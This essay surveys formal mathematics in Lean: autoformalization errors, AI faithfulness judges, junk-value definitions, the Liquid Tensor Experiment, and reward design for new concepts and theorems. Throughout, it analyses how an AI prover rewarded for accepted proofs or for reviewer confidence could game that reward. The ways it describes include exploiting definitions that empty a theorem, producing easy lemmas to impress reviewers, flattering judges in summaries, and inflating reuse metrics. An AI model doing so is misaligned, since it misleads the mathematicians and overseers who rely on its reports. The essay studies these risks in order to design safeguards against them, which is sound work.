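Newer models do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. An AI review classified 4 of the 54 rejections as real translation errors. This suggests that most of the rejections were due to the older judge rather than the translations, but it doesn't give the new models' error rate, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Opus 5.5 also did the first stage of the review, which included its own translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

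Even a good translator's errors can be much more common among the statements a prover proves than among all the statements the translator writes. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the formal statements and a small prover tried to prove them. On the fairly easy MATH-500, the prover succeeded on 46.0% of statements built from correct answers, and an automatic check flagged 9.6% of those successes as unfaithful. On the much harder AIME 2025, the prover succeeded on only 9.3%, and the check flagged 87.5% of those successes. The 87.5% figure rests on very few problems, but it fits the arithmetic of the Erdős case, since a weak prover facing hard problems mostly proves the statements that the translator got wrong.

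A person who writes the statement in advance gets no training reward, and has no reason to make a weak statement look strong unless they have a stake in the result. Lean's public benchmark, lean-eval, works this way. People review each problem before adding it, and Comparator checks the solutions automatically. People still make many mistakes. An, Min and colleagues (2026) audited 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, in *Ground False* and judged 204 unfaithful. Of those, 104 were false, so no one could prove them in a sound system. The other 100 are more dangerous in a benchmark, because a valid proof of one would look like a success.

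Careful review reduces errors but does not eliminate them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the files and found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections by then. They also run AI provers on the collection from time to time. Provers tend to find easy versions of a problem, so a proof prompts a second look at the statement and can expose an error in it.

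### AI judges of faithfulness

The Annals audit shows that AI models can find errors that human reviewers missed. Whether they can replace those reviewers depends on how many wrong statements they accept. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tested this on three sets of statements labeled correct or incorrect. The table gives the share of accepted statements that were wrong.

| Method | Special functions | University textbooks | ProofNet |
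|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| Mei and Douglas's combined checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |

These shares depend on how many wrong statements each set contained. More than half of the statements in the special-functions set were wrong, some deliberately, so its shares would be lower in ordinary use. The labels also aren't fully reliable. The combined checks reject many correct statements too, including 45.1% of those about special functions, while GPT-5.5 alone rejects 17.6%.

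Zhang and colleagues' pair of judges looks better. The pair agreed with a majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled problems translated by Aristotle, and the reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations the pair accepted. But judges can be inconsistent. GPT-5.2 gave very different grades, in one case 10 and 2, to essentially identical translations by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

The errors in all these tests were mostly accidental, whereas training would select for errors that get past the judge. A judge that supplies a reward would therefore probably have higher error rates than those above.

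Mei and Douglas's method makes persuasion harder by hiding comments from the model that translates the Lean statement back into English, so they can't influence the translation. Another model then compares the translation with the original. The method also includes checks that don't depend on a model's opinion. A numerical check evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. A vacuity check replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, usually because the hypotheses contradict each other.

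The vacuity check caught an error that every AI judge in the comparison missed. The original theorem listed the zeros of a certain function in order of absolute value, while the Lean version listed them in order of their real parts. No list of all the zeros can be in that order, so the Lean theorem was vacuously true. The mistake is easy to overlook because both orderings sound reasonable and seeing the contradiction takes some mathematics. However, the full vacuity check needs a finished proof, and neither mechanical check can detect that a true, non-trivial theorem is weaker than intended.

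### Short statements and deep definitions

A natural reply to these concerns is Miranda's point that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Errors in short statements are also easy to fix. AI models audited every file in the Annals dataset three times, and people reviewed the findings by hand, a level of checking that would not be possible for the full text of 50 long proofs. Nobody has reported another mistranslation since the dataset's release.

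This is a good reason to prefer reviewing statements, even though many of them contain mistakes. Some mistakes are much easier to see than others. In the twin prime example, the mistake is in a single line, and anyone who knows what to look for can find the missing `n < p`. In the Poincaré example, the Hausdorff condition was missing from a definition that the theorem used, so someone who read only the theorem would have seen nothing wrong.

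Research mathematics often depends on several layers of such definitions. Mei and Douglas ran their checks on 617 statements from six research-level projects, and experts who reviewed the flagged ones confirmed translation defects in 184, or about 30% of the total. The experts didn't report how many of these defects came from definitions, and unflagged statements may also contain defects. lean-eval limits the reviewers' work by asking for problems that rely mostly on Mathlib's definitions and need perhaps a page of extra setup. A system that develops a new theory can't stay within that limit, so reviewers must read its definitions as carefully as its theorems.

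## Definitions and who judges them

A definition only attaches a name to something and makes no claim, so a reviewer can't ask whether it is true. The kernel checks that the definition is well formed, for example that a function declared to return a real number does return one. If someone defines a "prime" as a number equal to 4, the kernel will accept a correct proof that every prime is even.

If a definition uses the name of an existing notion, reviewers can ask whether it captures that notion, and proofs can provide much of the answer. But they have nothing to compare a new notion with, so they have to ask whether it is worth having, which leaves much more room for persuasion.

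### How a definition can empty a theorem

In ordinary mathematics, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In Lean, it takes one line to prove that such a number exists:

```lean
theorem reciprocal_has_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The proof uses x = 0, because Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero. Functions in Lean return a value for every input of the declared type, so library authors choose an arbitrary "junk value" where no sensible one exists. This doesn't create a contradiction, since the rule that x · (1/x) = 1 still requires x to be non-zero.

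The convention saves a lot of work. Kevin Buzzard's standard example, in a 2023 discussion on the Lean forum, is the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which holds in Lean for every c, including zero. If division required a proof that the denominator isn't zero, even 1/(2/3 + 4/5) would need three such proofs. A contributor to a later discussion suggests writing it that way to see the problem. Another option is a logic with a third truth value for undefined statements, but Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that this would mean giving up classical logic for little in return.

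A theorem's truth can depend on a junk value that nobody thought about. Loeffler and Stoll describe how this nearly happened to the Riemann Hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Mathlib's version has to return something there. Loeffler first formalized the hypothesis as the claim that if ζ(s) = 0 and s isn't a negative even integer, then s has real part 1/2. Loeffler forgot to exclude s = 1. If the junk value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

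Nobody chose the value that Mathlib gives ζ(1). Mathlib builds zeta in several steps, one of which subtracts 1/(1 − s), and Lean evaluates this term as zero at s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem after the announcement. A delicate calculation then showed that Mathlib's ζ(1) is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Because this value isn't zero, the omission was harmless. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit such an oversight and convince mathematicians that it had settled a conjecture.

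A placeholder definition can do more damage. In a May 2025 thread on the Lean forum, a newcomer announced a full formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. A reader found code, marked as a stub in a comment, that defined zeta as 0 for every input. The newcomer replied that the current version had replaced all the stubs. But Johan Commelin, a mathematician who has led large Lean projects, pointed to a file in that version and wrote that it should be very easy to prove the hypothesis false from the definitions there.

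If zeta is defined as 0 everywhere, the hypothesis is false, because every number is a zero of the function, including 2, whose real part isn't 1/2. If it is defined as 1 everywhere, the hypothesis is true because zeta has no zeros. The kernel accepts both definitions. Writing `sorry` instead of a number would have revealed the gap in Lean's list of axioms, but an ordinary value like 0 or 1 doesn't appear there.

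### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a well-documented attempt to show that definitions mean what they should. In December 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for computer verification of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. One reason was that he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details of the proof. Commelin (2023) quotes another in *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, which was that Scholze had "occasionally been able to be very persuasive even with wrong arguments". He had twice received full marks for wrong solutions in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some top mathematicians had accepted a later proof of his with a fatal mistake.

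Commelin and about 15 others verified the central technical step in six months. Verifying the whole theorem took until 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

The theorem is that certain algebraic objects, called Ext groups, are zero. The Lean version is short and uses custom notation to resemble Scholze's original, but it depends on more than 1,000 definitions. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, point out that "evil" contributors could have defined every Ext group to be zero, which would have made the theorem trivial without changing how its statement looked.

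Commelin thinks it is unrealistic to check all those definitions by hand. He and Topaz propose judging a definition by how it behaves, much as a software specification describes what a component must do but not how it works inside. During the project, contributors would name a mathematical object, leave the placeholder `sorry` as its definition, and state the properties it should have. Others could use those properties immediately, while somebody filled in the definition and proved that the properties held.

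The team collected telling properties of the main objects in five short files for outside readers. Commelin and Topaz compare the reasoning to the "duck test", in which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. The strength of this reasoning depends on the tests.

The simplest test of a definition is a worked example. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes a proof that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n, the integers modulo n. For n = 5 the answer has five elements, so a definition that makes every Ext group zero would fail. But many other wrong definitions could give the right answer in one calculation.

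General properties can rule out more, though some are weaker than they sound. The Ext groups of related objects must fit together in a long exact sequence. A sequence made entirely of zeros is exact, so the evil definition would pass this test. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022) describes a set theory project in Isabelle whose team occasionally found that a definition meant something different from what they had assumed. They discovered this when they couldn't prove a supposedly trivial lemma, and were surprised that they had managed to prove the results around it.

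Proving that two definitions agree is stronger evidence, provided that people reached them by different routes, because the same mistake is then unlikely to occur in both. For example, the team built the space of measures in Scholze's theorem out of finite sets, then proved it equivalent to a version based on continuous functionals.

The strongest test is a proof that only one object has the listed properties. The real numbers form an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The project's files contain proofs that Lean's real numbers have these properties and that any other field with them is a relabelled copy. A reader who accepts the properties doesn't need to know how Lean constructs the real numbers. The files also contain a similar uniqueness result for Ext.

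### The zeta function in Mathlib

The same reasoning applies to Mathlib's zeta function, whose definition looks very different from the one in most textbooks. The familiar series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … converges only when the real part of s is above 1. Mathlib instead starts from an integral that involves Jacobi's theta function and gives values everywhere.

Loeffler and Stoll justify this construction by proving in Lean that ζ(2) = π²/6, that zeta satisfies Euler's formula, which writes it as a product over the primes, and that it has the expected symmetry between s and 1 − s. Euler's formula determines every value where the real part of s is above 1. In complex analysis, there is only one way to extend those values smoothly to the rest of the plane apart from s = 1, so any other correct construction must give the same function.

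These results don't cover s = 1, where the first formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis had an error. Mathematicians test a definition on the inputs they care about, but a prover rewarded for any valid proof can benefit from other inputs. So either the specification must cover the junk values or the theorem must exclude them.

Gomes and Kontorovich had written a different Lean version of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2020, using a related series. Loeffler and Stoll thought it would be interesting to prove the two versions equivalent but didn't attempt it. Such a proof would be further evidence that both versions are faithful.

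### Evidence and persuasion in the review of definitions

Good writing can't change the result of the kernel's check of whether a definition has some property, but whoever presents the definition chooses which properties to include. Fifty easy lemmas may impress a reviewer more than one difficult uniqueness theorem, even if a badly wrong definition would satisfy all fifty. An AI system rewarded for a reviewer's confidence would therefore have an incentive to produce the easy lemmas.

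Developers could reduce this incentive by having someone else choose the tests before the system writes the definition. For established notions, textbooks contain many possible tests. The tests also need to use terms that people already trust, because a system that defines both Ext and the groups in the test could define both incorrectly in ways that still pass the test.

Names and notation influence reviewers but are not evidence. A reader who sees `Ext` will tend to assume it means the usual Ext. Commelin mentions that some intermediate statements in the project even contain invisible characters. These are not meant to deceive, and they trigger automation while keeping the code readable.

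Commelin and Topaz think that mistakes that trivialize a theorem are quite rare, because an honest human author relies on a mental picture of the objects while writing the proof. This is a good argument about people, but it doesn't apply to a system trained only to get proofs accepted, because that training gives it no incentive to abandon a definition that makes its theorem suspiciously easy.

Scholze was sceptical that anyone could check the definitions at all. After the project ended, he said that it was easier for a human to be convinced that a proof contained enough ideas than to be certain that every definition in the statement was right. His confidence changed when he watched the team translate his manuscript line by line and catch small slips. His view is a difficulty for Miranda's argument that people can check the statement and leave the proof to the kernel, because he found the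 proof easier to assess even though his theorem has a one-line statement.

Uniqueness theorems resolve much of this objection because they let reviewers skip the construction of an object. But many notions have no convenient characterization, and even when one exists, somebody must still judge whether the listed properties are the right ones.

Library review provides another kind of evidence, since inclusion in a community library is typically a sign that a definition is "good", according to *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025). Contributors often arrive at such a definition by trial and error, "stress testing" it by proving standard theorems with it. Later users unintentionally test it again, and they have no stake in its author's success.

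But a good definition has to be more than faithful. Baanen (2025), in *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library*, notes that mathematicians move easily between several pictures of the real numbers, whereas in Lean they have to pick one definition. Reviewers therefore also care about convenience. One of Gusakov and colleagues' examples is a tool for applying a function to an element of an algebra, such as a matrix. Its developers started with a correct but awkward definition, then built a more convenient one on top that returns 0 when the required conditions fail. They recovered the lost information in separate lemmas. The decision was sensible, but it means that a definition in Mathlib may not behave as a textbook reader would expect on every input.

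### Concepts reshaped to fit a theorem

Lean can replace any defined name with its definition, so a new concept never makes an unprovable old statement provable. The concept's value has to come from making proofs easier to find or understand.

A reward based on the proof checker's verdict already encourages some useful definitions. In the April 2026 talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to prove that there are infinitely many primes without using Mathlib. It defined the factorial function, proved some facts about it, and completed a version of Euclid's argument. The theorem doesn't mention factorials, so nobody needed to approve the definition. Factorials and the argument are both standard, but the same reward would also encourage an original concept that made a proof possible. The reward would be no larger if that concept also helped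 with a hundred other theorems.

Mathematicians often adjust a concept until a theorem about it works. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (DeDeo, 2023) cites the dialogues in Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which students trade claims and counterexamples. The students gradually realize that their proofs aren't about quite what they thought, and they correct their terms as they go.

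In Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, for example, the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to define "polyhedron" to exclude solids with cavities, although other exceptions remain, such as some solids with tunnels through them. Another is to define a polyhedron as any solid for which the formula gives 2, which makes the theorem true by definition and leaves it with no content.

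The kernel would accept either definition. Excluding cavities is more respectable because one can recognise a cavity without counting anything, so the theorem still connects two different facts. Fitting a definition to its intended use can be legitimate. One mathematician told DeDeo that he sometimes assumes a suitable object exists, works through the interesting part of the argument, and then goes back to get the object right. A prover that can revise its definitions until a theorem passes has the same freedom, but rewarding it for passing doesn't discourage definitions that make the theorem empty.

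### What reward a new concept should earn

Experts in the field are the obvious judges of a new concept, because they can see connections that no existing measure captures and can give an opinion immediately. But an exposition that promises links to famous problems can lead them to rate the concept more highly before anyone has established those links. Endorsements also influence how work is received. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Commelin feared that mathematicians would be indifferent to a verification of Scholze's theorem, so before starting, he asked Scholze to vouch publicly for its importance.

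DeDeo argues that judgments of mathematical value ultimately rest on somebody's experience of getting stuck and finding that an idea helps. Everyone else relies on testimony. DeDeo himself, for example, has heard that the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory and geometry, is extremely important, but he has never tried to prove anything with it. Nobody yet has that experience with a concept that an AI system has just invented, so an expert who rates it on first reading is predicting its value.

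Developers might prefer to measure usefulness directly. One option is to reward a concept for shortening later proofs, after subtracting the cost of introducing it:

saving = total length before − total length after − length of the definition and its supporting lemmas

Suppose that a concept takes 4,000 characters to develop and shortens ten difficult proofs by 1,000 characters each. The net saving is 6,000 characters. Now suppose that a system gives a 10-character name to a 60-character phrase that appears 200 times. This saves nearly 10,000 characters but adds no mathematical idea.

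Counting proof steps instead of characters removes the reward for abbreviation, but the count then depends on the available tactics. De Moura shows one call to the `grind` tactic replacing 40 lines. A system that can write its own tactics could pack a long argument into one step, and if it also writes the original proofs, it could make them needlessly long. The measure is safer if other people supply the original proofs and the tactics stay fixed.

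Reuse is another natural measure of a definition's value, but a system that also writes the later proofs can use its own definitions throughout them. It could define "indivisible" to mean "prime" and use the new word in every theorem about primes. Counting only reuse by others is better, though people may use a definition because it was in the library first or because a famous mathematician recommended it.

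Network measures are more elaborate but have a similar weakness. DeDeo considers betweenness centrality, which measures how often a result lies on the shortest paths between other results in a network of dependencies. He imagines a "zombie mathematics" in which people celebrate a theorem for its centrality score and not for how it helps them reason. He thinks this is unlikely among curious mathematicians. It seems much more likely with a system rewarded for the score, since the system could raise the score by routing proofs through its own concept.

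A measure that is harder to game would compare how many theorems a prover can prove with and without the concept, using theorems that someone else chose and kept hidden from the system that invented the concept. If the prover proved 20 of 100 theorems without the concept and 35 with it, that would roughly resemble a person getting stuck and finding that an idea helps. The kernel would check every proof, so the reward need not depend on praise for the concept in the accompanying prose.

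A system might still attach a powerful lemma to a useless definition, so that any improvement in the prover's results came from the lemma. Testers could check for this by also giving the prover the same lemmas with the new term replaced by its definition. If it did just as well, the concept itself probably added little for that prover, although people might still find it helpful. The test also favors concepts that help with existing questions over those that lead to new ones, and whoever picks the hidden theorems has a large influence on the outcome.

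Scholze's work shows how long the evidence for a definition can take to arrive. He wanted condensed sets, a concept he developed with Clausen, to replace topological spaces in the foundations of mathematics. He thought this was tenable only if condensed sets also worked for real functional analysis, which depended on the theorem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The kernel's acceptance of the proof therefore supported the concept by confirming a result it needed.

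In 2020, however, Scholze wrote that the theorem "does not really have any applications so far". By September 2023, Commelin and Topaz reported that this work had led to new algebraic proofs of classical results in geometry. A reward based on reuse would have given the theorem almost no credit at first, while anyone who trusted Scholze's judgment would have rated it highly. Delaying a reward for three years isn't normally practical in a training run, so the reward for concepts like this one would have to be based on someone's forecast, and a persuasive exposition can raise that forecast.

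## Choosing which theorems to prove

Lean will certify that 37 < 38, that 37 < 39, that 37 < 40 and so on indefinitely, so researchers can't choose what to work on by validity alone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) shows how fast valid theorems accumulate even with a mechanical method. Joining every pair of k theorems with "and" gives roughly k² new ones, and repeating the step on each new set gives roughly k⁴, then k⁸. Ten theorems become about 10³² after five rounds, all of them valid but none worth reading. The paper compares an AI mathematician to a space probe on a new planet, and the example illustrates how little of what it finds would interest anyone.

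Choosing theorems includes deciding which results to show people as well as which to prove, since a system might prove a thousand theorems and present only ten. Developers can leave these decisions to people, reward a system for statements that are hard for its prover to prove, compute a score for how interesting a statement is, or train a model to imitate mathematicians' judgment. These options differ greatly in how much room they leave for persuasion.

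### Lists of open problems

If people choose the theorems before a prover starts, as they do in a benchmark of open problems, the prover has nothing to gain by arguing that they were good choices. Human mathematicians rarely work this way. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, Terence Tao recalls imagining as a student that "some sort of council of greybeards" handed out problems, and being shocked to learn that there was no such authority.

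*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind from the research organisation Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed the 652 problems still open there and picked 65, which became 68 conjectures in Lean. He chose only problems whose solution, if a human produced it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. An AI system has to prove each conjecture or its negation, and Comparator checks the result against the trusted statement. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access.

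A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. It disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs and proved one about how many primes must divide the pairwise sums of a set of numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, and the test accidentally gave it an advantage by metering its spending at about half the true rate. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by discarding a third success, which had actually cost $405.

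That discarded success was Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of his problems still open at the time. It asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same total. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra found a construction that gets below any such fraction for large enough n. In further attempts with larger budgets, it proved two more of the conjectures, bringing the total to five out of 68 at a computing cost of over $220,000.

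A fixed list of problems limits selective reporting as well as selective choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's complaint that in most reports of AI solving open problems, "successes are announced and failures are not". If a company announces ten solved problems, readers can't tell whether it tried twelve or a thousand. With the fixed list, everyone can see the 63 conjectures that Astra didn't resolve.

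A list can't make the choice neutral. Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and expects that every mathematician interested in Erdős problems would have made a different one. Seven of his problems concern Sidon sets (sets in which no two pairs of elements have the same sum), a favorite topic of both Erdős and Bloom. Where a problem was vague, he picked the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

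The problem remains even when researchers don't pick the theorems themselves. An earlier project ran a prover on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized in Lean by then, and resolved nine. The volunteers had in effect made the selection by formalizing what interested them, and the statements included variants of very different strength. Bloom used to criticize people for treating his website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI solved there were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the site revived them.

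The list format also excludes some good mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom could only use conjectures that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. They give no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer. Training a prover on this benchmark would therefore not reward it for finding such connections.

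Other lists have different exclusions. HorizonMath, which Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, accepts only answers that an ordinary program can check without a proof. In the largest group of its 113 problems, the task is therefore to find an exact formula for a number known only numerically. The problems must also have "scientific significance", but this only means that they come from the literature or active research. Two AI coding agents compiled the first long list and human experts narrowed it down. This seems a harmless way to save labor, but if training rewarded an agent for each problem the experts kept, the agent would gain by making dull problems sound important, and the incentive to persuade would return before any prover had started work.

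A much longer list still reflects its makers' taste. For *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gathered 12,151 records of research problems from 62 collections, but three collections supply about 85% of them. For a benchmark, they also collected 110 publicly posed problems that someone solved in 2026. According to the solution materials, an AI system supplied the key mathematics in 55 cases. Forty of the 110 came from the Erdős problems website, which supplies only about 5% of the full collection. This is partly because Yao and colleagues found many solutions by watching for status changes on lists like Bloom's. But Adamczewski and Bloom also note that the site has attracted a lot of attention from AI solvers. A well-organized list probably influences which problems get attempted, as well as providing a way to measure progress.

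Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark tests whether a system can solve problems someone else has posed, not whether it can find problems itself. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

### Rewarding difficulty

A system that invents its own statements needs a way to judge which ones are worth inventing. One easily measured signal is how hard a statement is for the current prover. In a self-play setup, one model proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them, and the first model earns a reward when a few of the attempts succeed and most fail. AlphaProof's scheduler used a related idea of "interestingness" to rank the problems it was given.

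This makes good sense as a way to train a prover. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If the prover succeeds with probability p, the chance that four attempts give a mixture is:

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

That is about 88% when p is 0.5, but only 4% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The prover therefore keeps learning if a model continues to propose statements of medium difficulty.

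The signal also leaves no room for persuasion, since it consists entirely of kernel verdicts and nobody reads or rates the conjecture. But a statement can be hard and pointless. Suppose that a prover can handle each of several unrelated exercises 80% of the time, and that its failures are independent. If the proposing model joins five of the exercises with "and", the prover will succeed about 33% of the time, and with ten it will succeed about 11% of the time. The combined theorem is harder but contains no new idea, and it is made by the same method that gave 10³² useless theorems above.

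Forbidding the word "and" would not exclude every statement with this defect. A question about the divisors of one arbitrary 200-digit number may be extremely hard, but almost nobody will care about the answer. A theorem may also be hard for a prover only because its proof needs a standard result that Mathlib lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can make their scores understate a model's mathematical ability. For the same reason, a reward for difficulty would overstate the depth of such theorems.

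Difficulty also changes as the prover improves. A conjecture that it proves once in twenty attempts this week may be routine next week, and the proposing model then stops being rewarded for it, even though the conjecture is just as interesting to mathematicians. Difficulty for the current prover is therefore a sensible way to choose what it should practise on, but a poor guide to which results people should hear about.

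### Computing a theorem's interest

Barkeshli and colleagues ask what else a system would need to discover mathematics on its own. Proving theorems is only a small part of their ten criteria. The system also has to propose definitions, pick out a few of its results as discoveries, and give reasons for picking them. The table covers six of the criteria, with an assessment of how someone might check each.

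| What the agent must do | How someone might check it |
|---|---|
| Produce verifiable proofs | Kernel verdict, if the proofs are formal |
| Recognise when a theorem is new, meaning not easy to prove from what it already knows | Give a prover the existing library and a fixed budget |
| Select a small number of its results as discoveries | A formula for interest, or a judge |
| Give reasons for the selection | Calculation if the reasons are numerical, a reader if they are in prose |
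| Produce a research program as well as proofs | Mostly expert opinion, at least at first |
| Keep making discoveries when its results are fed back into its knowledge | Repeated runs, with something to decide what counts as a discovery |

Newness in this sense is a better filter than difficulty alone. Once five exercises are in the library, a theorem that joins them isn't new, because anyone can prove it immediately. But a theorem about the arbitrary 200-digit number would still count as new.

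Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the agent could give its reasons for selecting a theorem in numbers instead of prose. It might estimate how much the theorem compresses the network of known proofs, much as a developer could measure how much a new definition shortens them. The fact about the 200-digit number compresses nothing, and a theorem made by joining five others compresses the network no more than the five do separately.

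As with definitions, the measure is safer if other people supply the proofs. But if the proofs come from Mathlib, the measure favors the subjects that interest Mathlib's contributors, and a theorem that opens up a new subject scores zero because that subject has no proofs to shorten.

Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether the structure of proofs alone could distinguish human mathematics from everything else that is provable. They consider it too bold to assume so, and compare the history of mathematics to evolution, in which natural laws constrain what can happen but chance events decide much of what does happen. If structure alone determined which theorems interest people, a reward formula might eventually measure that interest without asking anybody. To the extent that interest depends on history, the formula has to include information about what people have cared about, so the reward again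 depends on their opinions.

Their own list allows for this by calling for independent criteria, including human evaluation, to validate an agent's choice of discoveries. They also had several frontier AI models rate existing discovery systems against the ten criteria, which is reasonable for a rough survey. But if developers used such ratings as a reward, a system could raise its score by describing its selections attractively.

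### Predicting taste and flattering it

A more direct approach is to train a model on the judgments that mathematicians have already made. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematical judgment as the ability to tell a correct but boring result from one that might change how people think about a whole area. Citations are a rough public record of such judgments. A developer could show a model many pairs of papers from the same field and year, and train it to give each paper a score s so that:

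P(A has more citations than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A difference of 1 between two papers' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring paper has more citations. Developers could use expert ratings in the same way.

Whether such a model gains by predicting opinion or by influencing it depends on when people form the opinion. The citations of old papers are fixed, so a model trained on them can earn a reward only by predicting them. But suppose the developer then uses s to reward a second model, which proposes theorems and summarizes each one. The second model gains from anything that raises s. If papers that mention the Riemann Hypothesis tend to collect more citations, usually because their results bear on it, the second model can learn to mention it even when its theorem is unrelated. The three dashes that once helped to identify correct proofs would fail in the same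 way. If the reward came from experts' reactions to new proposals, or from future citations, the system could also gain by changing what people think.

A model of taste and a model that responds to flattering summaries may be equally accurate on old papers. A developer can tell them apart by rewriting the summary while keeping the formal statement fixed. A good model's score should change if the new summary adds relevant information, such as that the theorem implies a known conjecture, but not if it merely calls the theorem "fundamental". The developer can also require a Lean proof of such an implication before giving the model the claim.

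A stricter version would hide the system's prose and have a separate translator turn the formal statement into plain English. This removes most opportunities for flattery, although names chosen to impress would also have to be removed. It also removes much legitimate context. A judge who sees only an arbitrary-looking inequality won't know whether it is the missing step in somebody's research program.

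Developers could also test the model's forecasts by sealing its ratings and checking years later which theorems people had used. The ratings have to stay sealed because publishing a prediction that a theorem will be important may lead people to work on that theorem, which would help make the prediction true.

Even perfect prediction has limits, because mathematicians disagree about what is interesting. If Bloom's colleagues would each have made a different list, a model trained on their combined opinions will favor problems that many of them know. A theorem that matters enormously to twelve specialists may rank below one that a thousand people mildly like. Using citations adds another problem, because they partly measure how many people work in a field.

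Past opinion can also be a bad target. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience argues that over the past century, the profession came to attach more prestige to solutions and proofs than to understanding. A model that learned from that century's record would presumably learn the same preference. Even without flattering anyone, it would accurately reproduce a taste that some mathematicians now think was mistaken.

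The same writer believes that current AI models wouldn't have known how to ask the questions that led to compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster by reconstructing images from fewer measurements. This is an opinion, but a benchmark of existing problems can't refute it because the benchmark supplies the questions.

### Tao's argument against optimizing for solutions

All these methods are meant to find good theorems for a prover to prove. Tao argues that even a prover given excellent problems can do harm. He gave a public lecture on this at Caltech on 9 October 2026. He had first planned the talk as "Machine Assisted Proof", but he writes in his blog post *Math 2.0* (2026) that recent events had significantly changed it. Three days before the lecture, OpenAI had released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts.

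Tao's lecture slides, *Math 2.0* (2026), start from what he calls proof scarcity. Until recently, solving an open problem was rare and took great expertise, and mathematicians built many of their institutions and incentives around that scarcity. But proofs are unusually well suited to machine learning because people broadly agree on what counts as a correct one, computers can check them, they need no physical experiments, and there is a vast literature to train on. AI companies therefore prioritize problem-solving over work without those advantages, and mathematics is entering an era of proof abundance.

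The argument's central claim is that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. The proxy was fairly accurate while proofs were scarce, because a person usually had to understand a subject better to solve a hard problem in it. An AI system can now supply the solution without anyone gaining that understanding. According to The Indian Express, Tao concluded that continuing to optimize only for solutions is now "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long run. His essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) similarly describes problem-solving as the part of research where mathematicians' implicit goals differ most from their explicit ones.

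Tao explains how extra solutions could do harm, rather than just be less useful than they look. He says open problems act as "lighthouses", which help people explore the surrounding mathematics and aren't destinations in themselves. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final answer. If an automated prover reaches the answer first, people may never try the other approaches or have the ideas that would have come from them.

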